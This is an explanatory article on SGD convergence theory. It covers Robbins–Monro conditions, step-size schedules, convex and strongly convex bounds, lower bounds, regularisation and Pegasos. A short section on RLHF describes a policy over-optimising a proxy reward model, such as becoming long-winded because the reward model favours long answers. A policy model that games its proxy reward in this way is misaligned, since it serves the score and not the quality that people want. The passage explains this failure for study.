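# Convergence of stochastic gradient descent with step-size schedules and regularisation: from convex theory to deep networks and reward models

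## What does stochastic gradient descent do, and what does it mean for it to converge?

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) minimises a function by taking many small steps, each along an estimate of the downhill direction that is noisy but quick to compute. SGD and its close relatives train nearly all modern neural networks. The theory dates back to a 1951 statistics paper and includes exact theorems for convex functions, which are roughly bowl-shaped. The losses of deep networks are not convex, but practitioners often draw on the convex theory. How far this is justified depends partly on what they mean by "converge", which has at least four senses in this literature.

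### The training problem and the update

A model has a vector of parameters w (for a neural network, its weights, perhaps billions of numbers). A loss function f(w, z) measures how badly the model does on a single example z; the squared error of a prediction is a common choice. What one would like to minimise is the average loss over the whole distribution of examples, the expected risk

F(w) = E[f(w, Z)].

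We don't know that distribution, so we minimise the average loss on N examples drawn from it, called the empirical risk. We often add a regulariser, a term that penalises some solutions, such as those with large parameters. Weissmann (2026), in *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, separates this training task from the questions of whether the chosen model class contains a good model and whether a low training loss carries over to new examples. Convergence theory concerns only the training task. Below, F stands for either risk.

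Plain gradient descent moves w a little way against the gradient ∇F(w), the vector of partial derivatives. For an empirical risk that means a pass through all N examples to take a single step. SGD draws a few examples at random, a minibatch, and averages the gradients of those few. With g(t) for the result, the update is

w(t+1) = w(t) − η(t) g(t),

where η(t) > 0 is the step size, which most machine-learning writing calls the learning rate.

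Every example has the same chance of entering the minibatch, so the average of g(t) over all possible draws equals the full gradient: E[g(t) | w(t)] = ∇F(w(t)). The estimate is therefore unbiased, though it may be far from the full gradient on any one step. A minibatch of b independent draws gives an estimate with b times less variance than a single draw would.

An example with one parameter, w, shows the effect of the noise. There are two training examples, z = 1 and z = −1, each with loss ½(w − z)². The average loss is F(w) = ½w² + ½, which has gradient w and its minimum at w = 0. At each step, SGD picks one of the two examples with equal probability, so it uses w − 1 or w + 1 instead of the full gradient. Even if w starts at the minimum, the first step moves it to η or −η, where η is the step size. With a constant step size, w keeps fluctuating. In the long run its mean squared distance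 from 0 is η/(2 − η), so at η = 0.1 the expected loss is about 0.026 above its minimum. With η(t) = 1/t, starting from t = 1, w(t+1) is the average of the first t sampled values of z, which tends to 0.

### The Robbins–Monro problem

Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, were not minimising anything. They wanted the root of an equation M(x) = α, where α is a given number and M an increasing function that the experimenter does not know. The experimenter can only run a trial at a chosen level x and observe a noisy value y whose mean is M(x). One application they had in mind was bioassay: find the dose at which a fraction α of subjects responds, when each trial returns only "response" (y = 1) or "nonresponse" (y = 0). Their rule was

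x(n+1) − x(n) = a(n)(α − y(n)).

The dose goes down a little after a response and up after a nonresponse. When α = 0 and M is the slope of a convex loss, this rule is the SGD update with step size a(n), because a convex loss is at its minimum where its slope is zero.

Their proof follows the mean squared distance from the root θ, b(n) = E[(x(n) − θ)²], which changes at each step by

b(n+1) − b(n) = a(n)² e(n) − 2a(n) d(n).

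Here e(n) is the mean square of y(n) − α, and d(n), which is never negative, measures the average pull towards the root. The noise is multiplied by the square of the step size and the pull by the step size itself, so shrinking the steps reduces the noise more than the pull. If the squares a(n)² have a finite sum, the total contribution of the noise is finite. The step sizes themselves must still sum to infinity, or x might stop short of the root. The choice a(n) = 1/n meets both requirements. For bounded observations and an M that rises with positive slope through the root, Robbins and Monro proved that b(n) tends to zero. According to Weissmann, Blum proved in 1954 that x(n) also converges to the root with probability one, under what is now the standard pair of conditions: Σa(n) = ∞ and Σa(n)² < ∞. The 1951 paper also includes a variant, similar to a minibatch, that takes r observations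 at each level and uses their mean for the step.

### Convex, strongly convex, smooth, Lipschitz

What we can prove about SGD depends on the shape of F. The theorems draw on four properties of F. *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (Garrigos and Gower, 2023) defines them in general, but they are easiest to see in one dimension, where F′ is the slope of F.

- F is *convex* if it lies on or above each of its tangents: F(v) ≥ F(w) + F′(w)(v − w) for all v and w. An example is the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−w)), which slopes down towards 0 for ever and never gets there.
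- F is *strongly convex* with constant μ > 0 if it exceeds each tangent by at least a fixed quadratic: F(v) ≥ F(w) + F′(w)(v − w) + (μ/2)(v − w)². The function w² qualifies with μ = 2. The logistic loss does not, because it flattens out.
- F is *smooth* with constant L if its slope changes at a bounded rate: |F′(v) − F′(w)| ≤ L|v − w|. Again w² qualifies, with L = 2, and so does sin w with L = 1, although it is not convex. The function |w| fails, since its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero.
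- F is *Lipschitz* with constant G if F itself changes at a bounded rate: |F(v) − F(w)| ≤ G|v − w|. Here |w| qualifies, with G = 1, and w² fails on the whole line because its slope grows without limit. On the interval from −1 to 1 it passes with G = 2.

In many dimensions, the gradient replaces the slope and the Euclidean norm ‖·‖ replaces the absolute value. At a kink, such as the one in |w| at 0, the theory uses a subgradient, which is the slope of any line that touches the graph of F there and never rises above the graph. No function is both strongly convex and Lipschitz on the whole line, so theorems that assume both restrict w to a bounded region.

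The smoothness constant L limits the step size. A gradient-descent step of size η lowers an L-smooth loss by at least η(1 − ηL/2)‖∇F(w)‖², which guarantees a decrease only when η < 2/L. For the loss w², where 2/L = 1, any constant step size above 1 makes w change sign and grow in magnitude at every step.

A *stationary point* is a point where the gradient is zero. For a convex loss the tangent there is horizontal and F lies on or above it, so every stationary point is a global minimum. Without convexity it may be a merely local minimum, a maximum, or a saddle, from which the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. There is a useful middle ground, which Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, trace to Polyak in 1963. The Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition is

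F(w) − inf F ≤ ‖∇F(w)‖² / (2μ),

where inf F is the lowest value that F attains or approaches. Wherever the loss is high, then, the gradient must be large. Every strongly convex function satisfies the condition, and so do some functions that are not convex at all. Garrigos and Gower give w² + 3 sin² w, a bowl with ripples in its sides and still only one stationary point.

### Four meanings of convergence

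Someone who says a run "converged" may mean that the loss approached its minimum, that the gradient approached zero, that the parameters settled, or only that the loss stopped falling. A flat loss curve is evidence for the last of these, but most theorems are about the other three.

If the loss F is L-smooth and approaches its minimum, its gradient must approach zero, because ‖∇F(w)‖² ≤ 2L(F(w) − inf F). Without smoothness, the gradient may not approach zero. For example, the slope of |w| has size 1 at every point except zero, however close w is to zero.

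A vanishing gradient implies that the loss approaches its minimum only under further conditions. The PL condition is sufficient by itself. Convexity is sufficient if the parameters stay within a bounded distance of some minimiser w*, because F(w) − F(w*) ≤ ‖∇F(w)‖ · ‖w − w*‖. Without that bound, convexity is not enough. For example, the function x²/y is convex for y > 0 and has minimum 0, yet along the curve x = √y it equals 1 everywhere while its gradient tends to zero as y grows. For a general non-convex loss, the gradient can be small at almost any value of the loss.

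If the parameters converge instead, the loss also converges, by continuity. Weissmann proves for gradient descent that the limit is a stationary point, provided the step sizes sum to infinity. Without that condition, the steps can shrink too quickly for the algorithm to reach a stationary point. For example, gradient descent on |w| from w = 10 with step sizes ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on moves a total distance of only 1, so w converges to 9 even though the minimum is at 0.

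The reverse implication, from a minimal loss to settled parameters, holds for strongly convex losses, where (μ/2)‖w − w*‖² ≤ F(w) − F(w*). It fails for the logistic loss, which approaches its infimum only as w grows without bound. Networks behave the same way. *SGD Converges to Global Minimum in Deep Learning via Star-convex Path* (2019) reports runs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images, with the cross-entropy loss, which extends the logistic loss to many classes. The norm of the weights kept growing, roughly logarithmically, after the training loss was already near zero.

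Weissmann proves a convergence result for SGD on a smooth loss that is bounded below but need not be convex. If the step sizes satisfy the standard pair of conditions and the variance of the noise grows no faster than the loss, then with probability one the loss converges to a finite value and the gradient norm repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero. The theorem does not guarantee that this value is the minimum or that the parameters converge.

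A loss that has stopped falling implies none of the other three. In the coin-toss example with η = 0.1, the expected loss levels off at 0.026 above the minimum, but the parameter keeps fluctuating. This can happen without noise too. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, ran noiseless gradient descent on 100 sin θ₁ sin θ₂, for which L = 100 and the threshold 2/L is 0.02. At a step size of 0.01, the parameters quickly reached a stationary point. At 0.04, they ended up moving among a few points, so the time-averaged loss levelled off while the gradient never vanished.

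Zhang and colleagues found much the same in real networks. For both the image classifier ResNet-101, trained on the large photograph dataset ImageNet, and the language model Transformer-XL, the training loss flattened out while the norm of the full gradient stayed well away from zero. One ResNet run at a constant step size of 0.01 lasted 300 passes through the data, but it made no clear progress after about 50, and its gradient norm did not fall. On CIFAR-10, however, the gradient could go to zero. They say the gradient stays away from zero in tasks where the model does not overfit its data, which covers most large-scale training.

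The gradient norm can also mislead in the other direction, by not falling while the loss does. In the experiments of *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024), the norm fell on CIFAR-10 and for the language model BERT, hardly fell for the language model GPT-2, and rose on ImageNet, although the optimisers made steady progress on all of them. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) shows a language model of 120 million parameters whose gradient norm more than doubles towards the end of its run. A small gradient would not have worked as a stopping criterion in the runs where the norm rose or hardly fell.

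At a constant step size, the loss can also level off above its minimum. In the coin-toss example, the excess loss is roughly proportional to the step size η, so halving η after the curve has gone flat makes the loss fall again. *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar drop in large language models when the step size is reduced at the end of training.

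### Schedules

The schedule is the rule that sets η(t). Schaipp and colleagues follow the usual software convention and write it as η(t) = γ s(t), where s is the shape and γ is a number that scales the whole schedule. Practitioners tune γ separately for each shape. In the table, t runs from 1 to the horizon T, the total number of steps. WSD (warmup-stable-decay) has a brief rise, which the formula leaves out, then a constant stretch, then a cooldown that begins at step T₀. The third column gives the value of s halfway through a run of 1,000 steps, with the WSD cooldown in the last fifth.

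| Schedule | Shape s(t) | s(501) for T = 1,000 | Needs T in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 | no |
| Inverse square root | 1/√t | 0.045 | no |
| Inverse | 1/t | 0.002 | no |
| Linear decay | 1 − (t − 1)/T | 0.5 | yes |
| Cosine | ½[1 + cos(π(t − 1)/T)] | 0.5 | yes |
| WSD | 1 for t < T₀, then 1 − (t − T₀)/(T + 1 − T₀) | 1 | only to place the cooldown |

Of the three schedules with no end point, only 1/t meets both standard conditions, since the squares of 1/√t are 1/t and their sum diverges. Meeting them does not make 1/t the best choice. Kornowski and Shamir (2026), in *Gradient Descent's Last Iterate is Often (slightly) Suboptimal*, describe 1/√t as the standard choice in theory for convex losses and 1/t for strongly convex ones. The difference is due to the rates each can guarantee. Linear decay is WSD with the cooldown starting at the first step. Cosine has long been the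 default for large language models, often with a floor at a tenth of the peak instead of zero. Its whole shape depends on T, so it is a poor fit for runs that may later be extended. With WSD, one can extend the constant stretch and delay the cooldown.

Most large models train with AdamW rather than plain SGD. AdamW keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second, so each parameter effectively has its own step size. It also shrinks the weights by a small fraction at each step (weight decay), separately from this division. The theorems are mostly about SGD, while the experiments mostly use AdamW, a mismatch that Schaipp and colleagues acknowledge in their own work.

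### Reward models and policies

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard stage in training chatbots, the objective F may not be what one actually wants to optimise. Developers collect human judgements about which of two responses is better and train a network, the *reward model*, to score responses in agreement with those judgements, usually with the Bradley–Terry loss. They then train the language model, called the *policy* in this setting, to produce responses that score well. The score is a *proxy reward* that stands in for the *true reward*, the quality people actually care about, which nobody can write down as a formula. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective" and warns that training is prone to over-optimise it. All four meanings of convergence apply to the proxy reward, with the sign reversed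 because training now maximises, but none of them involves the true reward. If the reward model scores long answers too highly, a known failing, a policy that reaches the exact optimum of its objective will be long-winded, and a better optimiser will only produce that policy sooner.

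## How must the step size fall for SGD to converge on a convex loss?

On a convex loss, a step size that falls as 1/√t gives a guarantee that no other method can improve by more than a constant factor. If the loss is strongly convex with a known constant μ, a step size of 1/(μt) gives a much better guarantee. If the number of steps T is known in advance, the step size can stay constant during the run at a value proportional to 1/√T. These results are all based on one inequality with a five-line proof.

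### The basic inequality

Let w* be a minimiser of F, and let D = ‖w(1) − w*‖ be the distance from the starting point to it. Suppose that E‖g(t)‖² ≤ G² at every step, whatever the current parameters. This bounds both the full gradient and the noise, because E‖g(t)‖² is the squared length of the full gradient plus the variance of g(t). The modern proof, given here roughly as in Garrigos and Gower, tracks the squared distance to w*, as Robbins and Monro tracked the squared distance to the root.

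**Line 1.** Subtract w* from both sides of the SGD update and expand the square, writing ⟨a, b⟩ for the inner product:

‖w(t+1) − w*‖² = ‖w(t) − w*‖² − 2η(t)⟨g(t), w(t) − w*⟩ + η(t)²‖g(t)‖².

**Line 2.** Average over the random minibatch, with w(t) held fixed. The estimate g(t) is unbiased, so the full gradient replaces it in the middle term, and G² bounds the last term:

E‖w(t+1) − w*‖² ≤ ‖w(t) − w*‖² − 2η(t)⟨∇F(w(t)), w(t) − w*⟩ + η(t)²G².

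**Line 3.** A convex F lies on or above its tangent at w(t), in particular at the point w*. Rearranged, this says that the inner product is at least F(w(t)) − F(w*). Averaging over the earlier steps too,

E‖w(t+1) − w*‖² ≤ E‖w(t) − w*‖² − 2η(t)E[F(w(t)) − F(w*)] + η(t)²G².

**Line 4.** Add these up from t = 1 to T. Each squared distance appears once on the left and once on the right and cancels, except the first, which is D², and the last, which we can drop because it only helps:

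2 Σ η(t) E[F(w(t)) − F(w*)] ≤ D² + G² Σ η(t)².

**Line 5.** Divide by 2 Σ η(t). The left side is now a weighted average of the excess losses. Let w̄ be the average of the parameters with the same weights. Since F is convex, the loss at w̄ is no higher than the average loss (Jensen's inequality), so

E[F(w̄)] − F(w*) ≤ (D² + G² Σ η(t)²) / (2 Σ η(t)).

This is a guarantee for the averaged parameters. For the last iterate, the simple schedules carry an extra logarithmic penalty.

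With a constant step size η, the bound on the excess loss is D²/(2ηT) + ηG²/2. The first term comes from starting away from the optimum, and it shrinks as the number of steps T grows. The second comes from noise and overshooting, and more steps do not reduce it. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, at η = D/(G√T), where it equals DG/√T. For D = G = 1 and T = 10,000, this gives a step size of 0.01 and an excess loss of at most 0.01. Reducing the bound to 0.001 requires a hundred times as many steps and a step size one-tenth as large.

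The table evaluates the inequality for five schedules, again with D = G = 1.

| η(t) | Bound after 10,000 steps | Bound after 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.0051 |
| 0.001 | 0.051 | 0.0010 |
| 1/√t | 0.027 | 0.0039 |
| 1/t | 0.135 | 0.092 |

With a step size of 0.1, the bound has almost stopped improving by step 10,000. With 0.001, the bound is just as poor at that point because the parameters may not have moved far enough. Bu, Xu and Mao (2026) point out in *Convex Dominance in Deep Learning I* that practitioners see the same trade-off in deep networks, where larger step sizes reduce the loss faster but to a higher level.

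### The noise floor

The table shows only upper bounds, so it does not prove that SGD really stalls at a constant step size. On a quadratic we can calculate what happens exactly. Take F(w) = ½hw² and let the gradient estimate be hw plus noise with mean zero and variance σ². One step multiplies w by 1 − ηh and adds noise of variance η²σ², so

E[w(t+1)²] = (1 − ηh)² E[w(t)²] + η²σ².

For 0 < ηh < 2 the mean square settles where the two sides agree, at ησ²/(h(2 − ηh)). The excess loss is h/2 times that:

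ησ² / (2(2 − ηh)).

With h = σ = 1, as in the coin-toss example, reducing η from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers the floor from 0.026 to 0.0025, but SGD takes longer to reach it. The starting point's contribution to the excess loss shrinks by 19% a step at η = 0.1 and by only 2% a step at η = 0.01, so reducing it a hundredfold takes about 22 steps at the larger step size and 229 at the smaller.

*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) extends the result to any loss that is L-smooth and μ-strongly convex. If the noise has variance at most σ² and η is at most about 1/L, the expected excess loss falls geometrically towards a level no higher than ηLσ²/(2μ). On the quadratic, where L = μ = h, this bound is ησ²/2, about twice the true floor. If the noise shrinks to zero along with the gradient, a constant step size brings the loss to its minimum. The step size therefore has to fall only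 because of noise that persists at the minimum or, for a loss with kinks, because of overshooting.

The same work describes a way to get below the floor, which is to run at a constant step size until the excess loss falls to twice the floor, then halve the step size and repeat. Halving η halves the floor but also halves the rate of approach, so each stage lasts twice as long as the one before. A stage takes about ln 3/(ημ) steps, which for μ = 1 is 11 steps at η = 0.1, 22 at 0.05 and 44 at 0.025. The step size and the excess loss therefore both halve each time the total number of steps doubles, which means they fall as 1/t.

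Practitioners have long used a cruder version, step decay, which cuts the step size by a constant factor after each of several equal stages. Wang, Magnússon and Johansson (2021), in *On the Convergence of Step Decay Step-Size for Stochastic Optimization*, say that schedules falling as 1/t or 1/√t often perform poorly in practice because they start to decrease too early. They prove that with step decay on smooth, strongly convex losses, the last iterate's expected excess loss after T steps falls as (ln T)/T, which is slower than the best possible rate, 1/T, by a factor of ln T. For T = 10,000 and a cut by a factor of 10, their schedule has four stages of 2,500 steps.

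### What the Robbins–Monro conditions prevent

The two standard conditions, Σ η(t) = ∞ and Σ η(t)² < ∞, concern the two sums in the basic inequality.

Without the first, the algorithm can stop short of the minimum, and Kornowski and Shamir show by how much. Suppose the step sizes add up to a finite S of at least ½, and minimise w²/(4S) on the interval from −1 to 1, starting at w = 1. Even with exact gradients, w never gets below 1/e, about 0.37, so the excess loss stays above 1/(4e²S) for ever. A schedule that starts at 1 and halves at every step has S = 2 and leaves an excess loss of at least 0.017. (Robbins and Monro originally required that the ratios a(n)/(a(1) + … + a(n−1)) sum to infinity. By a classical theorem on series, this is equivalent to the first condition.)

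If the squared steps have an infinite sum, noise can go on disturbing the parameters indefinitely. But requiring a finite sum is stronger than necessary if only the expected loss has to converge. The bound on that loss tends to zero whenever the steps sum to infinity and the ratio Σ η(t)² / Σ η(t) tends to zero. As Weissmann notes, 1/√t meets this weaker condition even though its squares have an infinite sum. After T steps, the squares add up to about ln T and the steps to about 2√T, so the ratio tends to zero.

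We can't infer much about speed from either condition. A step size of 1/t meets both, but its bound after a million steps is the worst in the table because its steps add up to only 14.4 by then.

### Why 1/√t for convex losses and 1/(μt) for strongly convex ones

For a run of T steps, the best constant step size is D/(G√T). Setting η(t) = D/(G√t) gives each step the size that would suit a run ending there, so T need not be chosen in advance. The direct bound for this schedule is of order ln T/√T, where the logarithm comes from the large early steps. Averaging only the later part of the run removes the logarithm, as Nemirovski, Juditsky and colleagues (2009) prove in *Robust Stochastic Approximation Approach to Stochastic Programming* for parameters confined to a bounded region. The squared step sizes are proportional to 1/t, and over the second half of a run the 1/t terms sum to about ln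 2 ≈ 0.69 however long the run is, so the rate is 1/√T at every T.

Strong convexity changes line 3. The inner product there is now at least μ‖w(t) − w*‖², so the pull towards the minimiser is proportional to the distance, and

E‖w(t+1) − w*‖² ≤ (1 − 2μη(t)) E‖w(t) − w*‖² + η(t)²G².

If a is the current mean squared distance, the right side is smallest when the step size is μa/G², which lowers a by μ²a²/G². Because this decrease is proportional to a², a falls as 1/t. It is close to G²/(μ²t), and substituting that into μa/G² gives a best step size of 1/(μt). With this schedule, the mean squared distance is at most G²/(μ²t) from the third step on. If F is also L-smooth and w* lies inside the region, the expected excess loss of the last iterate, without averaging, is at most L/2 times that bound.

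In the coin-toss example, the expected excess loss with η(t) = 1/t is exactly 1/(2t) after t steps, or 0.00005 after 10,000 steps. A constant step size of 0.01 would have left it at 0.0025, fifty times as high.

The step size 1/(μt) starts very high when μ is small. With L = 1 and μ = 0.01, the first step size is 100, far above the stability threshold 2/L = 2. Weissmann avoids this by shifting the schedule to τ/(μ(t + s)), counting from t = 0, with τ ≥ 2 and s = τL/μ, so that it starts at 1/L and later behaves like 1/t. If a smooth function satisfies the PL condition, the same schedule with the PL constant in place of μ makes the loss fall as 1/t, even if the function is not convex.

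### Misjudging μ

The 1/t rate depends on knowing μ, and people rarely do. Nemirovski and colleagues give a simple example of what can go wrong. Minimise x²/10 on the interval from −1 to 1, with no noise at all, starting at x = 1. The true constant is μ = 0.2. Someone who believes it to be 1 will use the step size 1/t, and the update becomes

x(t+1) = (1 − 1/(5t)) x(t).

After a billion steps, x is still more than 0.01. Because x falls as t to the power −1/5, halving it takes 32 times as many steps. The loss falls as t to the power −0.4, slower than even the 1/√t rate achievable without strong convexity. With the correct step size, 5/t, the first step lands exactly on the minimum.

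With η(t) = θ/t and no noise, the distance to the minimum of a quadratic falls as t^(−μθ). The squared distance therefore falls at least as fast as 1/t only if θ ≥ 1/(2μ), and the theorem with noise needs θ strictly above that value. If θ is set to 1/μ using an estimate of μ more than twice its true value, θ falls below this threshold and SGD loses the 1/t rate.

Underestimating μ slows convergence much less. For large t the bound on the mean squared distance is about θ²G²/((2μθ − 1)t), and a θ five times too large raises this by a factor of only 2.8, so a low guess is safer when μ is uncertain. Some convex losses, such as x⁴, have no positive μ. For x⁴, Nemirovski and colleagues show that steps of θ/t make x fall only as 1/√(ln t). By their bound, starting from x = 1/6 with θ = 1, x is still above 0.03 after a billion steps.

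The schedules for general convex losses are much less sensitive to the choice of step size. Multiplying the best constant step size by θ increases the bound by a factor of (θ + 1/θ)/2, so a step size five times too large or too small increases the bound by a factor of 2.6 but keeps the 1/√T rate. This is what "robust" means in the paper's title. These factors compare guarantees, so the actual error on a particular loss may change by a different factor.

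### Lower bounds

No step-size schedule can beat these rates by more than a constant factor, and neither can any other method that uses only noisy gradients of the loss. Nemirovski and Yudin proved the first such lower bounds. Agarwal, Bartlett and colleagues (2010) sharpened them and added the strongly convex case in *Information-theoretic lower bounds on the oracle complexity of stochastic convex optimization*. For every method that makes T noisy gradient queries, there is a convex loss on which its expected error is at least a constant times DG/√T. For strongly convex losses, the lower bound is a constant times G²/(μT), once T is large enough.

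Their proof turns optimisation into guessing the bias of coins. A one-dimensional version of the idea uses the loss

F(w) = (½ + δ)|w + ½| + (½ − δ)|w − ½|

or its mirror image, where δ is small. Between −½ and ½ the slope is 2δ for one loss and −2δ for the other, so the minimum is at opposite ends. SGD picks one of the two absolute values at random, with probabilities ½ + δ and ½ − δ, and sees a slope of 1 or −1. Each query is therefore a toss of a slightly biased coin, and finding the minimum means finding out which way the bias goes. Over 10,000 tosses the fraction of heads has a standard deviation of 0.005. A bias of that size is hard to detect, and choosing the wrong end costs 2δ = 0.01. Agarwal and colleagues note that second derivatives would not help, and nor would seeing the whole randomly drawn function at each query.

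These limits don't apply to gradient descent with exact gradients. On a smooth, strongly convex loss, it converges geometrically, so it reaches an error of ε in on the order of ln(1/ε) steps, while SGD needs on the order of 1/ε. But each full step requires computing the gradients of all N examples. Ignoring constants, with a million examples and ε = 0.0001, gradient descent computes about nine million example gradients and SGD about ten thousand.

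### Where each assumption enters

Line 1 is algebra and holds for any loss. The assumptions come in afterwards, and each has its own effect if it fails.

The middle term of line 2 uses the assumption of *unbiased noise*. If the average of g(t) differs from the full gradient by a vector of length b, and w stays within a distance R of w*, the final bound grows by up to bR. Taking smaller steps or running longer does not remove this error. Line 2 also requires that η(t) not depend on the current minibatch, so the bound does not cover AdamW, whose effective step sizes depend on that minibatch.

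Line 2 also uses *bounded gradients*, in its last term. Without some limit on E‖g(t)‖², a single step can move the parameters arbitrarily far. Smoothness and bounded noise variance can replace the bound G, as in Weissmann's theorems, if the step size stays below a threshold set by L.

Line 3 uses convexity only to compare the current point with w*. Bu and colleagues point out that the inequality therefore needs to hold only along the path training takes. Line 5 uses convexity again, to pass from the average of the losses to the loss of the averaged parameters. If only the condition at line 3 holds, the bound still applies to an iterate picked at random with probability proportional to η(t).

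Line 4 relies on *a fixed objective*, because the distances cancel only if they are all measured from the same w*. If the minimiser moves by a small distance m at each step, and w stays within R of it, each step adds about 2Rm to the sum. At a constant step size, this adds about Rm/η to the bound on the average excess loss. Smaller steps increase this term because the parameters fall further behind the moving minimiser.

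## What does a regulariser add to the convex guarantee?

A regulariser can give a loss a minimiser that it otherwise lacks, speed up SGD, and limit overfitting. Each effect needs its own argument. The usual regulariser is the squared-norm penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², where λ > 0 sets its strength. Adding it to a convex loss improves SGD's convergence rate over T steps from 1/√T to 1/T, but only for the penalised loss. For the original loss, even the best choice of λ gives a guarantee of only 1/√T. The penalty helps more with overfitting than with speed, though SGD can also limit overfitting without it by using each example only once.

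### A unique minimiser

The logistic loss log(1 + e^(−w)) has no minimiser. Adding (λ/2)w² gives it exactly one, at about w = 3.4 for λ = 0.01 and w = 5.2 for λ = 0.001. The hinge loss max{0, 1 − w} is minimised at every w ≥ 1, and adding the same penalty with λ < 1 leaves only the smallest of these minimisers, w = 1.

The same thing happens with any convex loss F. The penalty exceeds each of its own tangents by exactly (λ/2)‖v − w‖², and F never falls below its tangents. The sum

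F_λ(w) = F(w) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

is therefore strongly convex with constant λ, and a strongly convex function has exactly one minimiser.

A large enough quadratic penalty makes a mildly non-convex function convex. For example, adding ½w² to the non-convex function sin w gives a convex function. Richards and Rabbat (2021) use this in their proofs in *Learning with Gradient Descent and Weakly Convex Losses*, although the penalty also biases the solution towards small parameters.

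### The price of the faster rate

With a penalty, people can replace the unknown μ in the step size 1/(μt) with λ, which they chose themselves. This is safe even if μ is larger than λ.

With step size 1/(λt), the guarantee for the averaged parameters contains a factor of ln T. Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, describe a variant that removes this factor by using step size 2/(λ(t+1)) and weighting w(t) in proportion to t in the average. If every gradient estimate of F has norm at most G and SGD starts from zero, the parameters stay within G/λ of zero, so the gradient estimates of F_λ have norm at most 2G. A calculation much like the basic inequality then bounds the expected excess of F_λ by 8G²/(λT).

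To get back to the original loss, let w* be a minimiser of F and w̄ the weighted average. The penalty is never negative, so F(w̄) ≤ F_λ(w̄). The minimum of F_λ is no higher than its value at w*, which is F(w*) + (λ/2)‖w*‖². Hence

E[F(w̄)] − F(w*) ≤ 8G²/(λT) + (λ/2)‖w*‖².

A larger λ speeds up the optimisation but moves the regularised minimiser further from w*. The table shows the bound for G = ‖w*‖ = 1.

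| λ | Cost of the penalty | Optimisation error, T = 10,000 | Total, T = 10,000 | Total, T = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.202 | 0.200 |
| 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.202 | 0.004 |

The two terms are equal at λ = 4G/(‖w*‖√T), where the bound is 4G‖w*‖/√T. Because SGD started from zero, ‖w*‖ is the initial distance D, so this is four times the bound DG/√T that a constant step size gives with no penalty. A tighter analysis could reduce the factor of four but could not improve the rate, because SGD on a penalised loss still uses noisy gradients of F and is therefore subject to the same lower bound of order DG/√T.

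These are worst-case figures, and the penalty can add less error. For example, with F(w) = |w − 1| and λ < 1, the penalty does not move the minimiser.

### Pegasos

The 1/T rate is a real gain when the penalised loss is itself the objective. The standard example is the support vector machine (SVM), a linear classifier. Each training example has a feature vector x and a label y of 1 or −1, and the SVM minimises the average of max{0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩} plus (λ/2)‖w‖². Shalev-Shwartz, Singer and Srebro introduced Pegasos, an SGD method for this problem, in 2007. At step t it picks one example, multiplies w by 1 − 1/t and, if y⟨w, x⟩ < 1, adds yx/(λt).

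Earlier analyses of SGD for SVMs required on the order of 1/ε² steps to come within ε of the minimum. In *Pegasos*, Shalev-Shwartz, Singer and colleagues (2011) prove that about 1/(λε) steps are enough, where λ is the regularisation strength, ignoring logarithmic factors and regardless of the number of training examples. In their experiments, Pegasos took 0.16 seconds to reach a preset accuracy on 781,265 news articles with λ = 10⁻⁴, while SVM-Perf, a fast specialised solver, took 3.6 seconds. Pegasos took twice as long, 0.32 seconds, on a forest-cover dataset with fewer examples (522,911) but a smaller λ of 10⁻⁶.

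The guarantee depends on penalising every parameter. Many SVMs add a constant b to the prediction and leave it out of the penalty. The objective is then piecewise linear in b, so it is no longer strongly convex, and the guaranteed rate drops back to 1/√T. Penalising b restores the faster rate but changes the problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did not use b in their experiments. They also returned the last iterate, which did better in practice than the average their main theorem covers.

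### Overfitting and stability

The penalty limits the gap between the training loss and the loss on new examples by making the solution insensitive to any single training example. *Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2009) gives a short proof, based on an argument by Bousquet and Elisseeff.

Let ŵ minimise the penalised training loss on n examples, and let ŵ′ minimise the same loss after one example is replaced with a fresh draw. Let d be the distance between ŵ and ŵ′, and suppose the penalised loss on each example is G-Lipschitz.

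1. By strong convexity, the original training loss is higher at ŵ′ than at ŵ by at least (λ/2)d².
2. The two training losses differ in only one term out of n, and ŵ′ is the minimiser of the new one. On the original training loss, ŵ′ can therefore be worse than ŵ by at most 2Gd/n.
3. Together these give d ≤ 4G/(λn), so the loss on any example changes by at most 4G²/(λn).

The generalisation gap, the expected difference between the loss on new examples and the loss on the training set, is also at most 4G²/(λn). A training example differs from a new one only in that ŵ depends on it, and replacing it in the training set would change ŵ's loss on it by at most that amount.

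With the penalty included, the expected excess loss on new examples is at most (λ/2)‖w*‖² + 4G²/(λn), which is the earlier trade-off with n in place of T. This bound is smallest when λ is about 2.8G/(‖w*‖√n), where it is about 2.8G‖w*‖/√n. With 10,000 examples and G = ‖w*‖ = 1, this λ is 0.028, and replacing one example moves the solution by at most 0.014.

This bound is on an average over training sets. For a guarantee that holds with 99% probability, the 2009 proof multiplies 4G²/(λn) by 100. The 2009 paper suggests that a much smaller factor would suffice, and *Stability and Deviation Optimal Risk Bounds with Convergence Rate O(1/n)* (2021) confirmed this with a high-probability bound of order (ln n)/n for strongly convex losses.

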